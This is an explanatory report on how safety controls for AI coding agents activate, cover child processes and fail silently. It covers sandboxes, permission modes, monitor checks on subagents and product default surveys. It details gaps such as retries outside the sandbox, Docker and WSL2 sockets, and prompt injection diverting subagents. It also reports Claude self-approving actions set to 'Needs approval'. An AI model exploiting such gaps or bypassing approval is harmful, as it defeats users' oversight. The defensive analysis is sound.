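# Ambient and explicitly invoked safety controls for AI agents, and how they fail

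## What ambient and explicitly invoked controls are

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and change files, run programs and reach the internet, sometimes for hours without further instructions. Coding agents do this on a developer's own computer, with the developer's files and passwords on it. Since an agent can delete the wrong directory or send private data to the wrong place, its makers and users surround it with safety controls. Ambient controls take effect because of where or how the agent runs, while explicitly invoked controls do nothing until the user switches them on or answers a question. Both kinds fail, and a failure is hardest to correct when the user still believes the control is working. It therefore matters which kind fails with less warning, and what happens to each kind when an agent hands its work to another program.

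### One short session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests fail. The model proposes running `npm test`, a command that starts a JavaScript project's tests. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of OpenAI's agent platform, explains that a model can propose a command but cannot execute it. Other software runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop repeats until the model stops proposing commands. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model tools, runs its actions and applies permissions.

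The harness passes `npm test` to a shell. The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for operating systems, defines a shell as a program that interprets text input as commands. The shell starts npm as a child process, meaning a process (a running program) that another process creates. npm then starts another shell to run the command that the project's files define as "test", and that shell starts the test program. Some commands also open a subshell, a copy of the shell process whose changes cannot affect the original, according to the GNU Project's Bash manual. Every program receives environment variables when it starts, which are pairs of a name and a value, such as the location for temporary files. A child process gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*.

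The developer has seen two words, and at least four programs have run. Each step from one to the next is a context boundary, a point where work passes to another shell, process, tool, subagent or service, and where a control may or may not follow. (A subagent is a further AI agent to which the first one delegates part of a task.)

### Activation, enforcement and coverage

An ambient control takes effect because of the environment or a default, without the user doing anything in that session. An explicitly invoked control takes effect only after the user enables it with a command, a setting or a flag (an option added to the command that starts a program), or answers a prompt.

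Both definitions concern only a control's activation (how it comes on). They don't specify its enforcement (what makes it binding) or its coverage (which actions it applies to), so a control that comes on by itself may still be weak or apply to few actions.

The shell sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good example of why the three should be distinguished. A sandbox is a limit that the operating system enforces on the files and network a process can reach. This one is off by default. A user can turn it on from the `/sandbox` panel, with a flag for a single session, or with a line in a settings file, and an administrator can turn it on for a whole organisation. The same mechanism restricts the commands however the sandbox is turned on.

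Its enforcement is strong because the operating system applies the limits to the running process. The limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests, as `npm test` can, since the project's own files determine what it runs. Claude Code's permission rules apply to far more tools, but the harness evaluates them before a command runs, based on the command's text, so a rule that allows `npm test` allows whatever the test script contains. A request typed into the conversation, such as "leave the archive folder alone", is weaker still, because it works only if the model complies.

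The sandbox restricts only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it, as do hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in a session) and local MCP servers (helper programs that connect the agent to other services). Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a folder, for example, does not stop the agent's file-reading tool from reading it. To isolate all of these as well, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper.

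### A scale of activation

A saved setting fits both definitions. It is explicitly invoked because the user had to enable it, and ambient because it takes effect in every later session without further action. The two kinds of control differ in degree, and five cases illustrate the range.

The approval prompt, at one end, is a request that the user allow or refuse one proposed action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code waits for the user's consent to most shell commands, file edits and network connections. In Auto mode, a model called a permission checker allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode is now the product default for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's glossary. Managed settings are at the other end. An administrator delivers them, and Anthropic says users cannot override them.

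| Case | What the user does | Example from Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt per action | Answers every time | Manual mode asks before most shell commands |
| Command typed each session | Repeats one act at every start | A launch flag turns the sandbox on for one session |
| Setting saved once | Acts once, then not again | A line in the user's settings file turns the sandbox on in all projects |
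| Product default | Nothing, but can change it | A session starts in auto mode |
| Limit from an administrator or host | Nothing, and cannot change it | Managed settings require the sandbox for every developer |

The scale measures how much the user has to do, not how easily the protection can be left out. A prompt requires more from the user than anything else in the table, but the user can't forget it because the action doesn't proceed without an answer. A launch flag takes much less effort, but a developer in a hurry may leave it out and see a session that looks normal.

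Controls also move along the scale, sometimes without the user intending it. When a user picks a mode in the `/sandbox` panel, Anthropic's software saves the choice for the current project, so what may feel like a one-time command becomes a setting for that project only. Similarly, if a sandboxed command tries to contact a new internet host and the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves a rule that allows the host in later sessions. The permission is then ambient, and the control covers one fewer host.

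Not every limit that an organisation sets up belongs at the far end, either. A team can add a dev container, a ready-made isolated environment, to a project's files. Anthropic regards this as only a convention, because Claude Code also runs without a container, and a developer who starts the agent outside the container gets none of its protection. To enforce the convention, the organisation needs another tool, such as device management software that prevents the agent from running elsewhere.

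### Silent failure and the four failure types

When a control cannot work, it fails open if the action goes ahead anyway and fails closed if the action is stopped. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent harness, can do either. If a program the sandbox depends on is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. An optional setting makes it exit at startup instead, which makes the failure hard to overlook.

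A control fails silently when it does not protect and nothing the user sees shows this. A control that fails open can still display a clear warning, and whether the user sees one can depend on the interface as much as on the control. For instance, in certain sessions that start in Manual mode, the terminal displays a notice that auto mode is not the organisation's default, but Anthropic notes that the VS Code extension shows nothing. Testing a control by hand can also mislead. Commands that a user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so a forbidden command that succeeds there does not show whether the sandbox would block the agent. To test the sandbox, the user has to ask the agent to run the command.

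Controls fail to protect in four ways, any of which can be silent:

- Never on: the control did not come on at all. A developer enables the sandbox in one project and works without it in the next.
- Lapsed: the control was on and stopped. An instruction typed early in a long conversation drops out when the harness summarises the conversation to save space.
- Not covering: the control is on, but the action lies outside it. The sandbox keeps shell commands out of a folder, and the agent's file-reading tool opens it.
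- Wrong decision: the control is on and covers the action, but lets harm through. A user approves a command that deletes the wrong directory.

The example of a lapse is a documented risk. Anthropic warns in its glossary that instructions given only in conversation may not survive the automatic summary. A wrong decision includes any harmful action that a control covers and its policy allows, even if nobody judged that particular action. For example, the sandbox lets commands write to the project's own directory, so an agent can ruin the code there without crossing any limit.

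Controls that judge actions one by one can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope or dangerous actions that a control lets through. An out-of-scope action, or overreach, is one that goes beyond what the user authorised. The false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that the control blocks. A checker that blocked everything would be useless despite its miss rate of zero, because its false-block rate would be 100%.

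Later sections name the failure type that each study observed, because a finding about one type rarely carries over to another. For example, an experiment on how well people judge approval prompts measures wrong decisions, but it doesn't show how often people forget to turn a sandbox on.

### Three older principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security. Under fail-safe defaults, the principle closest to the question of warning, designers start with no access and list the conditions that allow it, rather than start with open access and list exceptions. One reason for this is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block a legitimate request, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which "may go unnoticed in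 normal use".

The Claude Code sandbox contains both designs. Its list of permitted internet hosts starts empty, so in Manual mode the user gets a prompt the first time a command needs an unlisted host. But sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer by default, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to protect. If the user forgets to list a password file, it stays readable, and the user sees no sign of the omission during ordinary work.

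Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as "don't ask again" does. Psychological acceptability requires an interface that is easy enough for people to apply the protection correctly as a matter of routine and that matches their own idea of what they want to protect. Users who must translate that idea into a very different language will make errors. Claude Code has a small example of this problem, since a full file path begins with one slash in the sandbox settings and with two in the permission rules for the file tools.

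The principles can conflict. A prompt before every action comes close to complete mediation, but answering so many prompts can wear a person out. Saltzer and Schroeder write that the principles serve best as warnings, not absolute rules, and that a design that violates one deserves careful review.

### Ambient authority

In computer security, "ambient" already describes a power rather than a limit. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the user can be a program. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails. The paper instead favours capability systems, in which a program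 must hold a specific reference to each resource it uses, and that reference carries the right to use it.

Ambient authority is power that a program has without requesting it, and an ambient control is a limit that applies without the user asking for it. In the `npm test` session, the test program and everything it starts run with the developer's own access, including access to files unrelated to the project, unless some control narrows that access. A missing control can be hard to notice partly because a test script that reads a private key opens the file in the ordinary way, just as the developer would.

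## What system manuals say about controls crossing process boundaries

When an agent runs `npm test`, at least four programs start one after another. A control that covers the first may not cover the last, depending mainly on where the system stores it. A shell keeps some settings in its own memory, and these apply only to that shell and copies of it. Environment variables pass to child processes, but they affect only the programs that read them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can attach a limit to a process, and every descendant then inherits it. None of these controls affects a service that was already running when the control took effect.

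Whether a control is ambient or explicitly invoked doesn't reliably indicate which processes it covers. An alias that loads whenever the developer opens a terminal is ambient, but it doesn't work inside scripts the developer runs there. A sandbox that the developer has to request in each session is explicitly invoked, yet it covers the sandboxed command and everything that command starts.

System manuals are good evidence of whether a new process inherits a control, because the system's designers decide that. They don't show how often agents encounter process boundaries in practice, or whether an agent ever seeks one out to escape a control. Those questions need experiments and field records.

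### Aliases, functions and start-up files

An alias is a word that a shell replaces with other text before it runs a command. A developer can use one as a safety control by making `rm`, the command that deletes files, an alias for `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion. The Open Group's *alias* (2024), the POSIX standard's page on aliases, says that an alias affects the current shell and its subshells, but not the shell's parent process or any program the shell starts. The standard's developers intended this limit because they considered aliases useful mainly to people typing at a terminal and thought that scripts should normally run without them. Some versions of the Korn shell, a Unix shell, could export aliases to scripts, which the standard permits only as an explicit extension. IBM's *Command aliasing in the Korn shell or POSIX shell* describes such an option. Without it, a new Korn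 shell does not inherit the old one's aliases.

Bash, the GNU Project's shell, is stricter. According to GNU's *Aliases*, a Bash process running a script ignores all aliases, even those the script defines, unless someone has turned on an option.

The loss can go unnoticed. Fonse (2008) sent a GNU mailing list a short script in which a function turned that option on, made `ls` an alias for `ls -l` (a detailed file listing) and then listed a directory. The trace shows Bash running plain `ls`. GNU documents the cause. Bash replaces aliases when it reads a command, and it reads a whole function before executing any of it, so an alias defined inside a function is not available until the function has finished. No error appeared because plain `ls` is a working command.

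Another user's script made `abc` an alias for `pwd`, which prints the current directory, and Bash printed the error "abc: command not found". Ramey (2001), the maintainer of Bash, replied by quoting the rule about scripts. Neither user's alias worked, but only the one with an invented name produced an error. A protective alias normally has the same name as a real command so that it takes effect when people type that command. If the alias doesn't work, the unprotected command runs without an error, so the control fails open and silently. Neither message concerned a safety control and both are old, but the current manual still contains the rules behind them.

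GNU advises that "for almost every purpose, shell functions are preferable to aliases". A shell function is a named group of commands. manpagez's *Command Execution Environment*, a copy of an older edition of the Bash manual, lists functions among what a shell can inherit from its parent through the environment, but its entry for aliases mentions only those the user defines in the shell. A function the developer has exported can therefore reach a script that a new Bash process runs.

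Developers usually keep aliases and functions in a start-up file such as `~/.bashrc`. An interactive Bash reads that file when it starts, according to the copy of the Bash manual page hosted by LUGoNS, a Linux user group. When Bash starts in order to run a script, it instead reads whatever file the environment variable `BASH_ENV` names, according to GNU. If `BASH_ENV` is empty, Bash skips this step, and protection that exists only in `~/.bashrc` is never on in the script, even though it works when the developer tests it in a new terminal. Pointing `BASH_ENV` at the right file helps with functions, but aliases in that file still need a separate option to work in the script.

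### Directories, environment variables and the search path

Some settings take effect because of where the user is working. For example, the tool direnv sets environment variables when a developer's shell enters a certain directory and clears them when it leaves. Programs started from that shell inherit the values.

Claude Code has its own directory-triggered settings, stored in a file inside the project. The meaning of a rule can depend on which file holds it. In Anthropic's example, a sandbox configuration blocks the whole home directory and then permits ".", the current directory. In the project's settings file, "." means the project. In the user's personal settings file, it means Claude Code's own configuration folder, so the project stays blocked. Putting the rule in the personal file by mistake therefore fails closed, and the developer will notice as soon as a command cannot read the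 code.

Project settings pose a more serious problem, because whoever writes a project also writes its settings, and developers often download projects from strangers. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore ignores some settings when they come from a project, including the one that turns off the sandbox's file restrictions. The sandbox also stops commands from writing to the settings files, since a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Users can forbid such retries, but before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override that choice.

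Child processes inherit environment variables but can ignore them. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code sets variables that direct commands to a proxy, an intermediary program that checks each internet host against the permitted list. Tools such as `curl` and npm use these variables, but plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them and would connect unchecked if the variables were the only control. However, the operating system gives sandboxed commands no direct route to the network, so those tools can't connect even to permitted hosts and typically fail with an error such as "Network is unreachable".

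Passwords and access tokens in environment variables pass from one process to another the same way protections do. Claude Code users can list variables for the harness to delete before each sandboxed command. The list doesn't affect programs outside the sandbox, but a separate setting strips credentials from all the processes Claude Code starts.

Wrapper programs also depend on an environment variable, PATH, which lists the directories the system searches for commands. A wrapper has the same name as an ordinary command and sits in a directory that the system searches first. It checks the request and then calls the real program. Because PATH is an environment variable, a wrapper can work in scripts and build tools where an alias would not. It covers a launch only if the launching program looks up the command by name and has the same PATH.

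Anthropic's documentation says that a variable placed in front of a command can change which program runs, so Claude Code sends such commands through its regular permission checks even when it would otherwise approve sandboxed commands automatically. The documentation also warns against letting sandboxed commands write to directories on the search path, because another program may later run the files there, perhaps with more access than the command that wrote them.

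### Limits that the kernel attaches to a process

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the procedure. The program first creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of action it covers, such as deleting files or opening network connections. Landlock will refuse all actions of those kinds unless a rule allows them, and it does not restrict other kinds. The program then adds rules, for instance that it may delete files within one directory, and applies the ruleset to itself. The restrictions then bind the program and every process it later creates, and nobody can remove them. A restricted program can add further rulesets, up to 16 in all, and an action is allowed only if every ruleset permits it.

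By default, a Landlock ruleset restricts only the thread that applied it and that thread's descendants. A thread is a line of execution within a process, and a process can have several. Other threads already running in the same process stay unrestricted unless the program uses an option available in newer versions of Landlock. The program can also keep using files it opened before it applied the ruleset.

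Landlock's coverage depends on the kernel as well as on the rules. Its developers have added new kinds of restriction over the years in numbered versions. Before version 3, no ruleset could stop a program from truncating a file, which can erase its contents, and before version 4, none could restrict network connections. Since a program's author cannot know which kernel a user has, Salaün recommends protecting as much as the kernel permits. If the kernel has no Landlock, the sample code prints a message and carries on. If the kernel has an old version, the code drops the restrictions that version lacks and prints nothing. The same program can therefore have less coverage on one machine than on another without the user seeing any difference.

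A refusal is easier to notice, though the system log does not always record it. When Landlock refuses access to a file, the program receives an error code, which it may or may not show to the user. By default, the system log records refusals for a program that restricted itself, but not for other programs it starts. The reasoning is that a program's author should know how that program behaves but cannot know how every other program behaves.

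seccomp, another Linux mechanism, filters system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the kernel. Child processes have the same filters as their parent, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF*, and *seccomp(2)*, the manual page for the call that installs a filter, adds that the filters survive when a process starts a new program. The kernel documentation warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". A filter sees the type of request and its numerical arguments, but it cannot follow a memory address to the text stored there, so it cannot tell one file name from another. The filter's author also decides how loudly it acts: it can end the process, return an error, or record the call and let it through.

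Linux namespaces give a process its own view of a resource such as the network. A new process shares its parent's network namespace unless the parent requests a new one, according to Debian's copy of the manual. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux relies on this. It runs each command in a network namespace with no outside connection, and the command's child processes start there too.

On macOS the sandbox uses Seatbelt, which the Chromium browser's developer documentation describes as an informal name for the system's sandbox interface. The documentation says that a policy applies to a process and its children. Apple's *SANDBOX(7)* (2010) likewise states that new processes inherit their parent's sandbox. It also describes a limitation similar to Landlock's. The system generally checks access when a program opens a file, so a program that already has a file open for writing can keep writing to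 it.

According to *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026), when one process passes an open file to another, the rights Landlock attached at opening stay with the open file, even if the receiving process has no restrictions of its own. A limit can therefore reach a process that could not have inherited it from a parent process. For example, if a restricted program opens a file without the right to truncate it, an unrestricted program that receives the open file cannot use it for truncation either.

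### One deletion, five launches

Suppose a developer's interactive Bash shell has the alias that makes `rm` prompt for confirmation before deleting. The program that started the shell also applied a Landlock ruleset that allows deletion only inside the project directory. An attempt to delete a file outside that directory can start in any of five ways.

| How the deletion starts | The alias | The Landlock rule | Any sign that protection has gone? |
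|---|---|---|---|
| The user types `rm` | Holds: an interactive Bash expands aliases (GNU) | Holds: it binds the shell and its later children (Salaün) | Nothing has gone: `rm` asks, and the kernel returns an error (Salaün) |
| In a subshell | Holds: an alias extends to subshells (The Open Group) | Holds: the copy inherits the restrictions (Salaün) | Nothing has gone: a subshell is a copy of the shell (GNU Project) |
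| In a script | Gone: Bash ignores aliases in scripts by default (GNU) | Holds: it binds all descendants (Salaün) | None for the alias: plain `rm` runs, as plain `ls` did for Fonse |
| By a build tool | Gone: an alias does not reach programs that the shell starts (The Open Group) | Holds: it binds all descendants (Salaün) | None for the alias: "command not found" appears only if no real command has its name (Ramey) |
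| By a service that was already running | Absent: the service is neither the shell nor a subshell (The Open Group) | Absent: the service is not a descendant (Salaün) | None: Landlock logs refusals, and it refuses nothing here (Salaün) |

The alias fails in three of the five launches, and the only clue each time is that the confirmation question does not appear. A developer watching a script's output might not notice that it is missing. Typing `alias` in the terminal does not help much either, because the shell correctly lists the protective alias as present there, even though the alias does not cover work done elsewhere.

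The first row may not apply to an agent at all. The harness starts the agent's commands, so whether the developer's aliases affect them depends on how the harness starts the shell.

The Landlock rule fails only in the last row, where the restricted program sends a request to a service that then deletes the file. Changing the file rules wouldn't prevent this, because the service started before the ruleset existed, or from another parent, and uses its own access. A ruleset can, however, block the request. Programs on one computer often reach services through Unix sockets, which are local connection points. Since version 6, Landlock can stop a restricted program from connecting to one kind of socket created by outside processes, and since version 9 it can do the same for the kind that appears as a file on disk. If the ruleset includes these restrictions and the kernel supports them, the connection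 fails with an error. On older kernels, these restrictions aren't available.

### Where Claude Code's sandbox follows the work

Claude Code's sandbox uses the kernel mechanisms described above, through Seatbelt on macOS and the open-source tool bubblewrap on Linux, so scripts and subprocesses inherit its limits. *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, confirms this.

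Other boundaries depend on how Claude Code works. It runs subagents in the same process as the session that created them, with the same sandbox configuration, so the sandbox covers a subagent's shell commands whenever it covers the main session's. A background session has its own process, and the sandbox covers its commands only if its own settings enable it. Two delegated tasks can therefore look alike to a developer but have different protection. Anthropic also advises putting the address of a company's proxy in the settings file, which ensures that background agents get it too.

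The built-in file and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. So do several smaller helpers, including the language servers that analyse code, the monitors that plugins install and the command that fills in the status line. The file and web tools still follow permission rules, but the helper processes run with the user's full access. When Claude operates applications through the screen, it works on the real desktop, and a permission prompt for each application replaces the sandbox.

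Shell commands can also leave the sandbox by design, because some tools do not work inside it. If a sandboxed command fails, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user sees a prompt with "(unsandboxed)" in its title, and in auto mode the permission checker decides. But if the user has saved a rule that allows the command, the rule also covers the retry and no prompt appears, even though the user may have assumed the command would run in the sandbox. Users can add a rule that forces a prompt for such retries, or switch the retries off.

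Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code compares the list with the text of the whole command line, and every command in a chain has to match. An entry for `docker` does not match a script that calls docker internally, so that script stays sandboxed. Text matching is a weak way to prohibit commands, as with permission rules, but here an incomplete match leaves the stronger protection in place.

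Anthropic's list of security limitations also includes two cases like the one in the last row of the table. Docker, which runs programs in containers, works through a service that is already running on the computer and accepts requests through a Unix socket. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to this socket "effectively grants access to the host system". On macOS, applications can send each other instructions called Apple Events, which the sandbox blocks by default. If the user permits them, a sandboxed command can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

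An ordinary installation on Windows can contain such an opening. Claude Code's sandbox works on Windows only within WSL2, a Linux system that runs alongside Windows. When a program inside WSL2 starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket. Claude Code can block that socket only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can start a Windows program, which the limits on the command's own process don't cover. The `/sandbox` panel shows an extra tab when the filter is missing, but the user has to open the panel to see it.

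### Checks when a subagent takes over

A sandbox can still apply when an agent hands work to a subagent, whatever the work is for, but a permission checker needs to take the work's purpose into account because it has to judge whether the user authorised each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its requests to run commands or use other tools). Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the checker to a bad decision, and removes the output of tools because an attacker might have planted instructions there.

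Delegation disrupts this arrangement because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tells a subagent to delete some from the shared server. A checker with access only to the subagent's session would find a clear instruction to delete those branches and a matching action. But the user never gave that instruction, and may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

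Anthropic runs the checker when an agent delegates a task to a subagent, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's choice. If the checker refuses, the subagent does not start the task. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates what the script does, not just the wording of the command.

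When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews its full history of actions, because instructions in a web page or file can divert a subagent partway through a harmless assignment (prompt injection). If the review finds a problem, Claude Code passes the results to the main agent with a security warning in front.

The check at delegation is therefore stronger than the check on return, because refusing a delegation prevents the work, while the return check runs after the subagent has already acted. The return check's warning goes to the main agent and can only influence what it does with the results, so protection at that point depends on a model acting on the warning. Anthropic publishes error rates for the checker as a whole, but not for each handoff separately.

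The checker returns each refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and the agent carries on, so the user may not learn of it immediately. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

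## Which controls agent products turn on by default

Even a limit that all of an agent's child processes would inherit has no effect unless it is turned on. For users who change no settings, the product's defaults determine which controls are running. Three surveys from 2026 are relevant to those defaults, and the largest found that coding agents leave about half of their security mechanisms for the user to enable.

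### Forty coding agents and ten mechanisms

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 coding-agent harnesses, 27 of which they classed as open-source and 13 as closed. They began with 56 candidates and kept those that were maintained, let an agent run code and had enough public material to assess. Open-source projects also needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Three developers read the manuals and any available source code, and labelled everything related to security. They and a fourth developer then grouped the 44 labels into ten mechanisms.

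Ten mechanisms in 40 products make 400 combinations to check. Two researchers and three language models rated each one independently on a five-point scale:

- Default-enforced: the mechanism is on after a clean installation, and no single public setting turns it off.
- Configurable-off: it is on, but one setting or flag turns it off.
- Opt-in: it exists, but the user has to enable it.
- Absent: there is positive evidence that the product lacks it. A manual's silence did not count.
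- Unknown: the evidence is missing or contradictory.

A rating stood if at least three of the five raters chose it. For the 18 combinations without a majority, the two researchers and a third decided the rating together. In the final ratings, 205 mechanisms were implemented, 83 were absent and 112 were unknown. Of the 205 implemented, 109 were opt-in and 96 were on by default, including 32 that the user could not turn off with a single setting.

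The split differs greatly between mechanisms. The first five rows of the table below match the totals that Zhu and colleagues report. The last five come from counting the individual votes they published, and include only products on which at least three raters agreed, which leaves out five of the 205 implementations.

| Mechanism | What it does | Products with it | On by default | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
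| Auto-approve | Skips some or all approval prompts | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes | 31 | 1 | 30 |
| MCP permissions | Limits which outside tools the agent can use | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Audit logging | Records actions for later review | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Prompt-injection filtering | Flags or removes planted instructions | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Path restriction | Limits which files the agent can read or write | 18 | 14 | 4 |
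| Project trust | Holds back a project's own settings and code until the user trusts it | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Command denylist | Blocks listed dangerous commands | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Network isolation | Blocks connections that nobody has permitted | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Command allowlist | Lets listed commands run, while others may need approval | 17 | 1 | 16 |

The overall figure includes auto-approve (the first row), which removes protection, so a product is safer when auto-approve is opt-in. Without that row, 92 of the remaining 175 implementations are on by default. Audit logging is nearly always on, but it records harm without preventing it. Excluding it as well leaves 72 of 153 on by default, which is still about half.

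Products that have these mechanisms usually restrict file access by default but leave network access open. A new user is therefore more likely to be protected from an agent that writes to the wrong folder than from one that sends data to the wrong place. Read-only mode is opt-in almost everywhere because a coding agent that cannot change files cannot do most of its work.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

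"Unknown" ratings are more common for closed products (69 of 130) than for open-source ones (43 of 270). Zhu and colleagues report good agreement among the raters (0.74, where 1 is perfect), but they excluded every "unknown" vote from that calculation. The two researchers both gave a definite rating in only 192 of the 400 combinations.

The ratings also cover only whether a control is on by default, not how it is enforced. The raters classed path restriction as on by default in both Claude Code and Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent. In Codex, the operating system enforces the restriction. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the raters were presumably counting the permission checks in its harness. In the same team's attack tests, turning on path restriction stopped every attack against Codex but made no difference in Claude Code.

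A survey can also miss recent product changes. All five raters recorded auto-approve in Claude Code as opt-in, using a definition that includes auto modes. But Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans two weeks before the survey's cutoff of 31 August. The survey's source code came from version 2.1.88, recovered from a published package, and the new default requires version 2.1.228 or later.

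Anthropic's documentation changes quickly. Soldani (2026) checked *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against it in August and again in November. In those twelve weeks, Anthropic added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203.

Even an accurate, current survey of documentation cannot show how a particular user has configured a product, or whether a control started on that user's machine. Zhu and colleagues recommend that providers display the settings in force so that users can check their own sessions.

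### What products offer, and what a setting does

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys the kinds of control that 21 production systems offered in April 2026, whether or not they were on by default. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. None used intent anchoring, in which a second model checks each action against the user's request. None let users label data sources as trusted or untrusted, although eight academic papers had proposed ways to do so.

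Counting a product's controls can make weak and strong ones look alike. Wang and colleagues note that rules in production systems are often plain-language files, which work only if the model follows them. Soldani thinks the most persistent mistake in current practice is believing that such a file constrains an agent. He treats instructions as advice, and permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as enforcement.

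Wang and colleagues took the count of zero for intent anchoring as a sign that companies had found people more reliable than automated checks. That reading now looks doubtful. Anthropic had already released auto mode as a preview in March, and its checker blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for, which seems to fit the definition of intent anchoring. By August, auto mode was the default for many users. The count may have been low because the method was new, rather than because companies had considered and rejected it.

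Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, a user could set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one test it created an email draft, and the researchers found the action logged in the browser's developer console as requiring no approval. No setting guaranteed that Claude would ask every time, so a user could only rule out actions they hadn't approved by blocking the tool.

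This is a silent failure of an explicitly invoked control. The user has chosen approval prompts and the setting still reads "Needs approval", but a model is making some of the approval decisions.

Other mismatches concerned how long a permission lasted and where it applied. Once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the session. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old one restored it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without approval.

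Codex was the clearest of the five products about automatic approval, which it controlled with an explicit setting that was off by default. Michael and Roesner could observe only the products' behaviour, because all five were closed to them, and a model's decisions can vary between attempts. They still found a discrepancy that a survey of documentation would probably have missed.

The researchers also reviewed 21 systems for managing an agent's permissions, nearly all of them from academic papers. Five predict from context what the agent should be allowed to do, so the user specifies nothing. This would make permissions ambient, but only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

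### Codex and Claude Code start from opposite defaults

Codex applies its sandbox automatically. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can normally write only within the current workspace, has no network access, and asks before going beyond those limits. At launch, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files; otherwise, it recommends read-only mode. On some setups, it stays read-only until the user trusts the folder.

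If a user lifts the default network limit on commands, those commands can connect anywhere unless the user also enables a separate feature that restricts destinations. A user who needs only one download site may therefore give commands access to the whole internet. Giving the agent full access also switches web search from OpenAI's stored index, which it normally uses, to live pages, where hostile instructions are harder to screen out.

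On Linux, Codex's sandbox depends on bubblewrap, as Claude Code's does. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex tries a bundled substitute. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex shows a warning at start-up when bubblewrap is missing or the substitute cannot work. A warning makes the problem visible, but it is a weaker safeguard than refusing to start.

A project's configuration file can override the user's Codex settings only if the user has marked that project as trusted (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*). Administrators can also forbid full access or turning off approval prompts.

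The table compares these defaults with two of Claude Code's controls.

| Control | On by default? | If it cannot work | Can the agent get past it? | Can a project's files loosen it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex sandbox | Yes | Codex tries a substitute and shows a warning | Yes, with approval | Only in a project the user trusts | OpenAI, Vaughan |
| Claude Code sandbox | No | Commands run without it, unless the user has chosen to make Claude Code exit | Yes, by retrying a failed command outside, unless the user forbids retries | Yes, in some ways, unless an administrator requires the sandbox | Anthropic |
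| Claude Code auto mode | Yes, in most interactive sessions | The session starts in Manual mode, or the unchecked action does not run | A user can approve some blocked actions | They can select some other modes, but not the one that skips all checks | Anthropic |

Other products combine the same mechanisms differently. According to the raters' votes that Zhu and colleagues published, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot restrict file paths by default but leave users to turn on network isolation. Cursor, an AI code editor, turns on network isolation by default, but the raters could not determine whether it also restricts file paths by default.

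Project trust is on by default in Gemini CLI and Copilot and opt-in in Cursor. In tests with a folder marked as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start, while Claude Code, Codex and Copilot carried on. Users will notice a refusal, but it may push them into trusting the folder just to get work done.

### Turning on Claude Code's sandbox and keeping it on

Commands may run outside Claude Code's sandbox even when the setting that enables it is on. Two other settings control what happens when the sandbox cannot start and when a command fails inside it.

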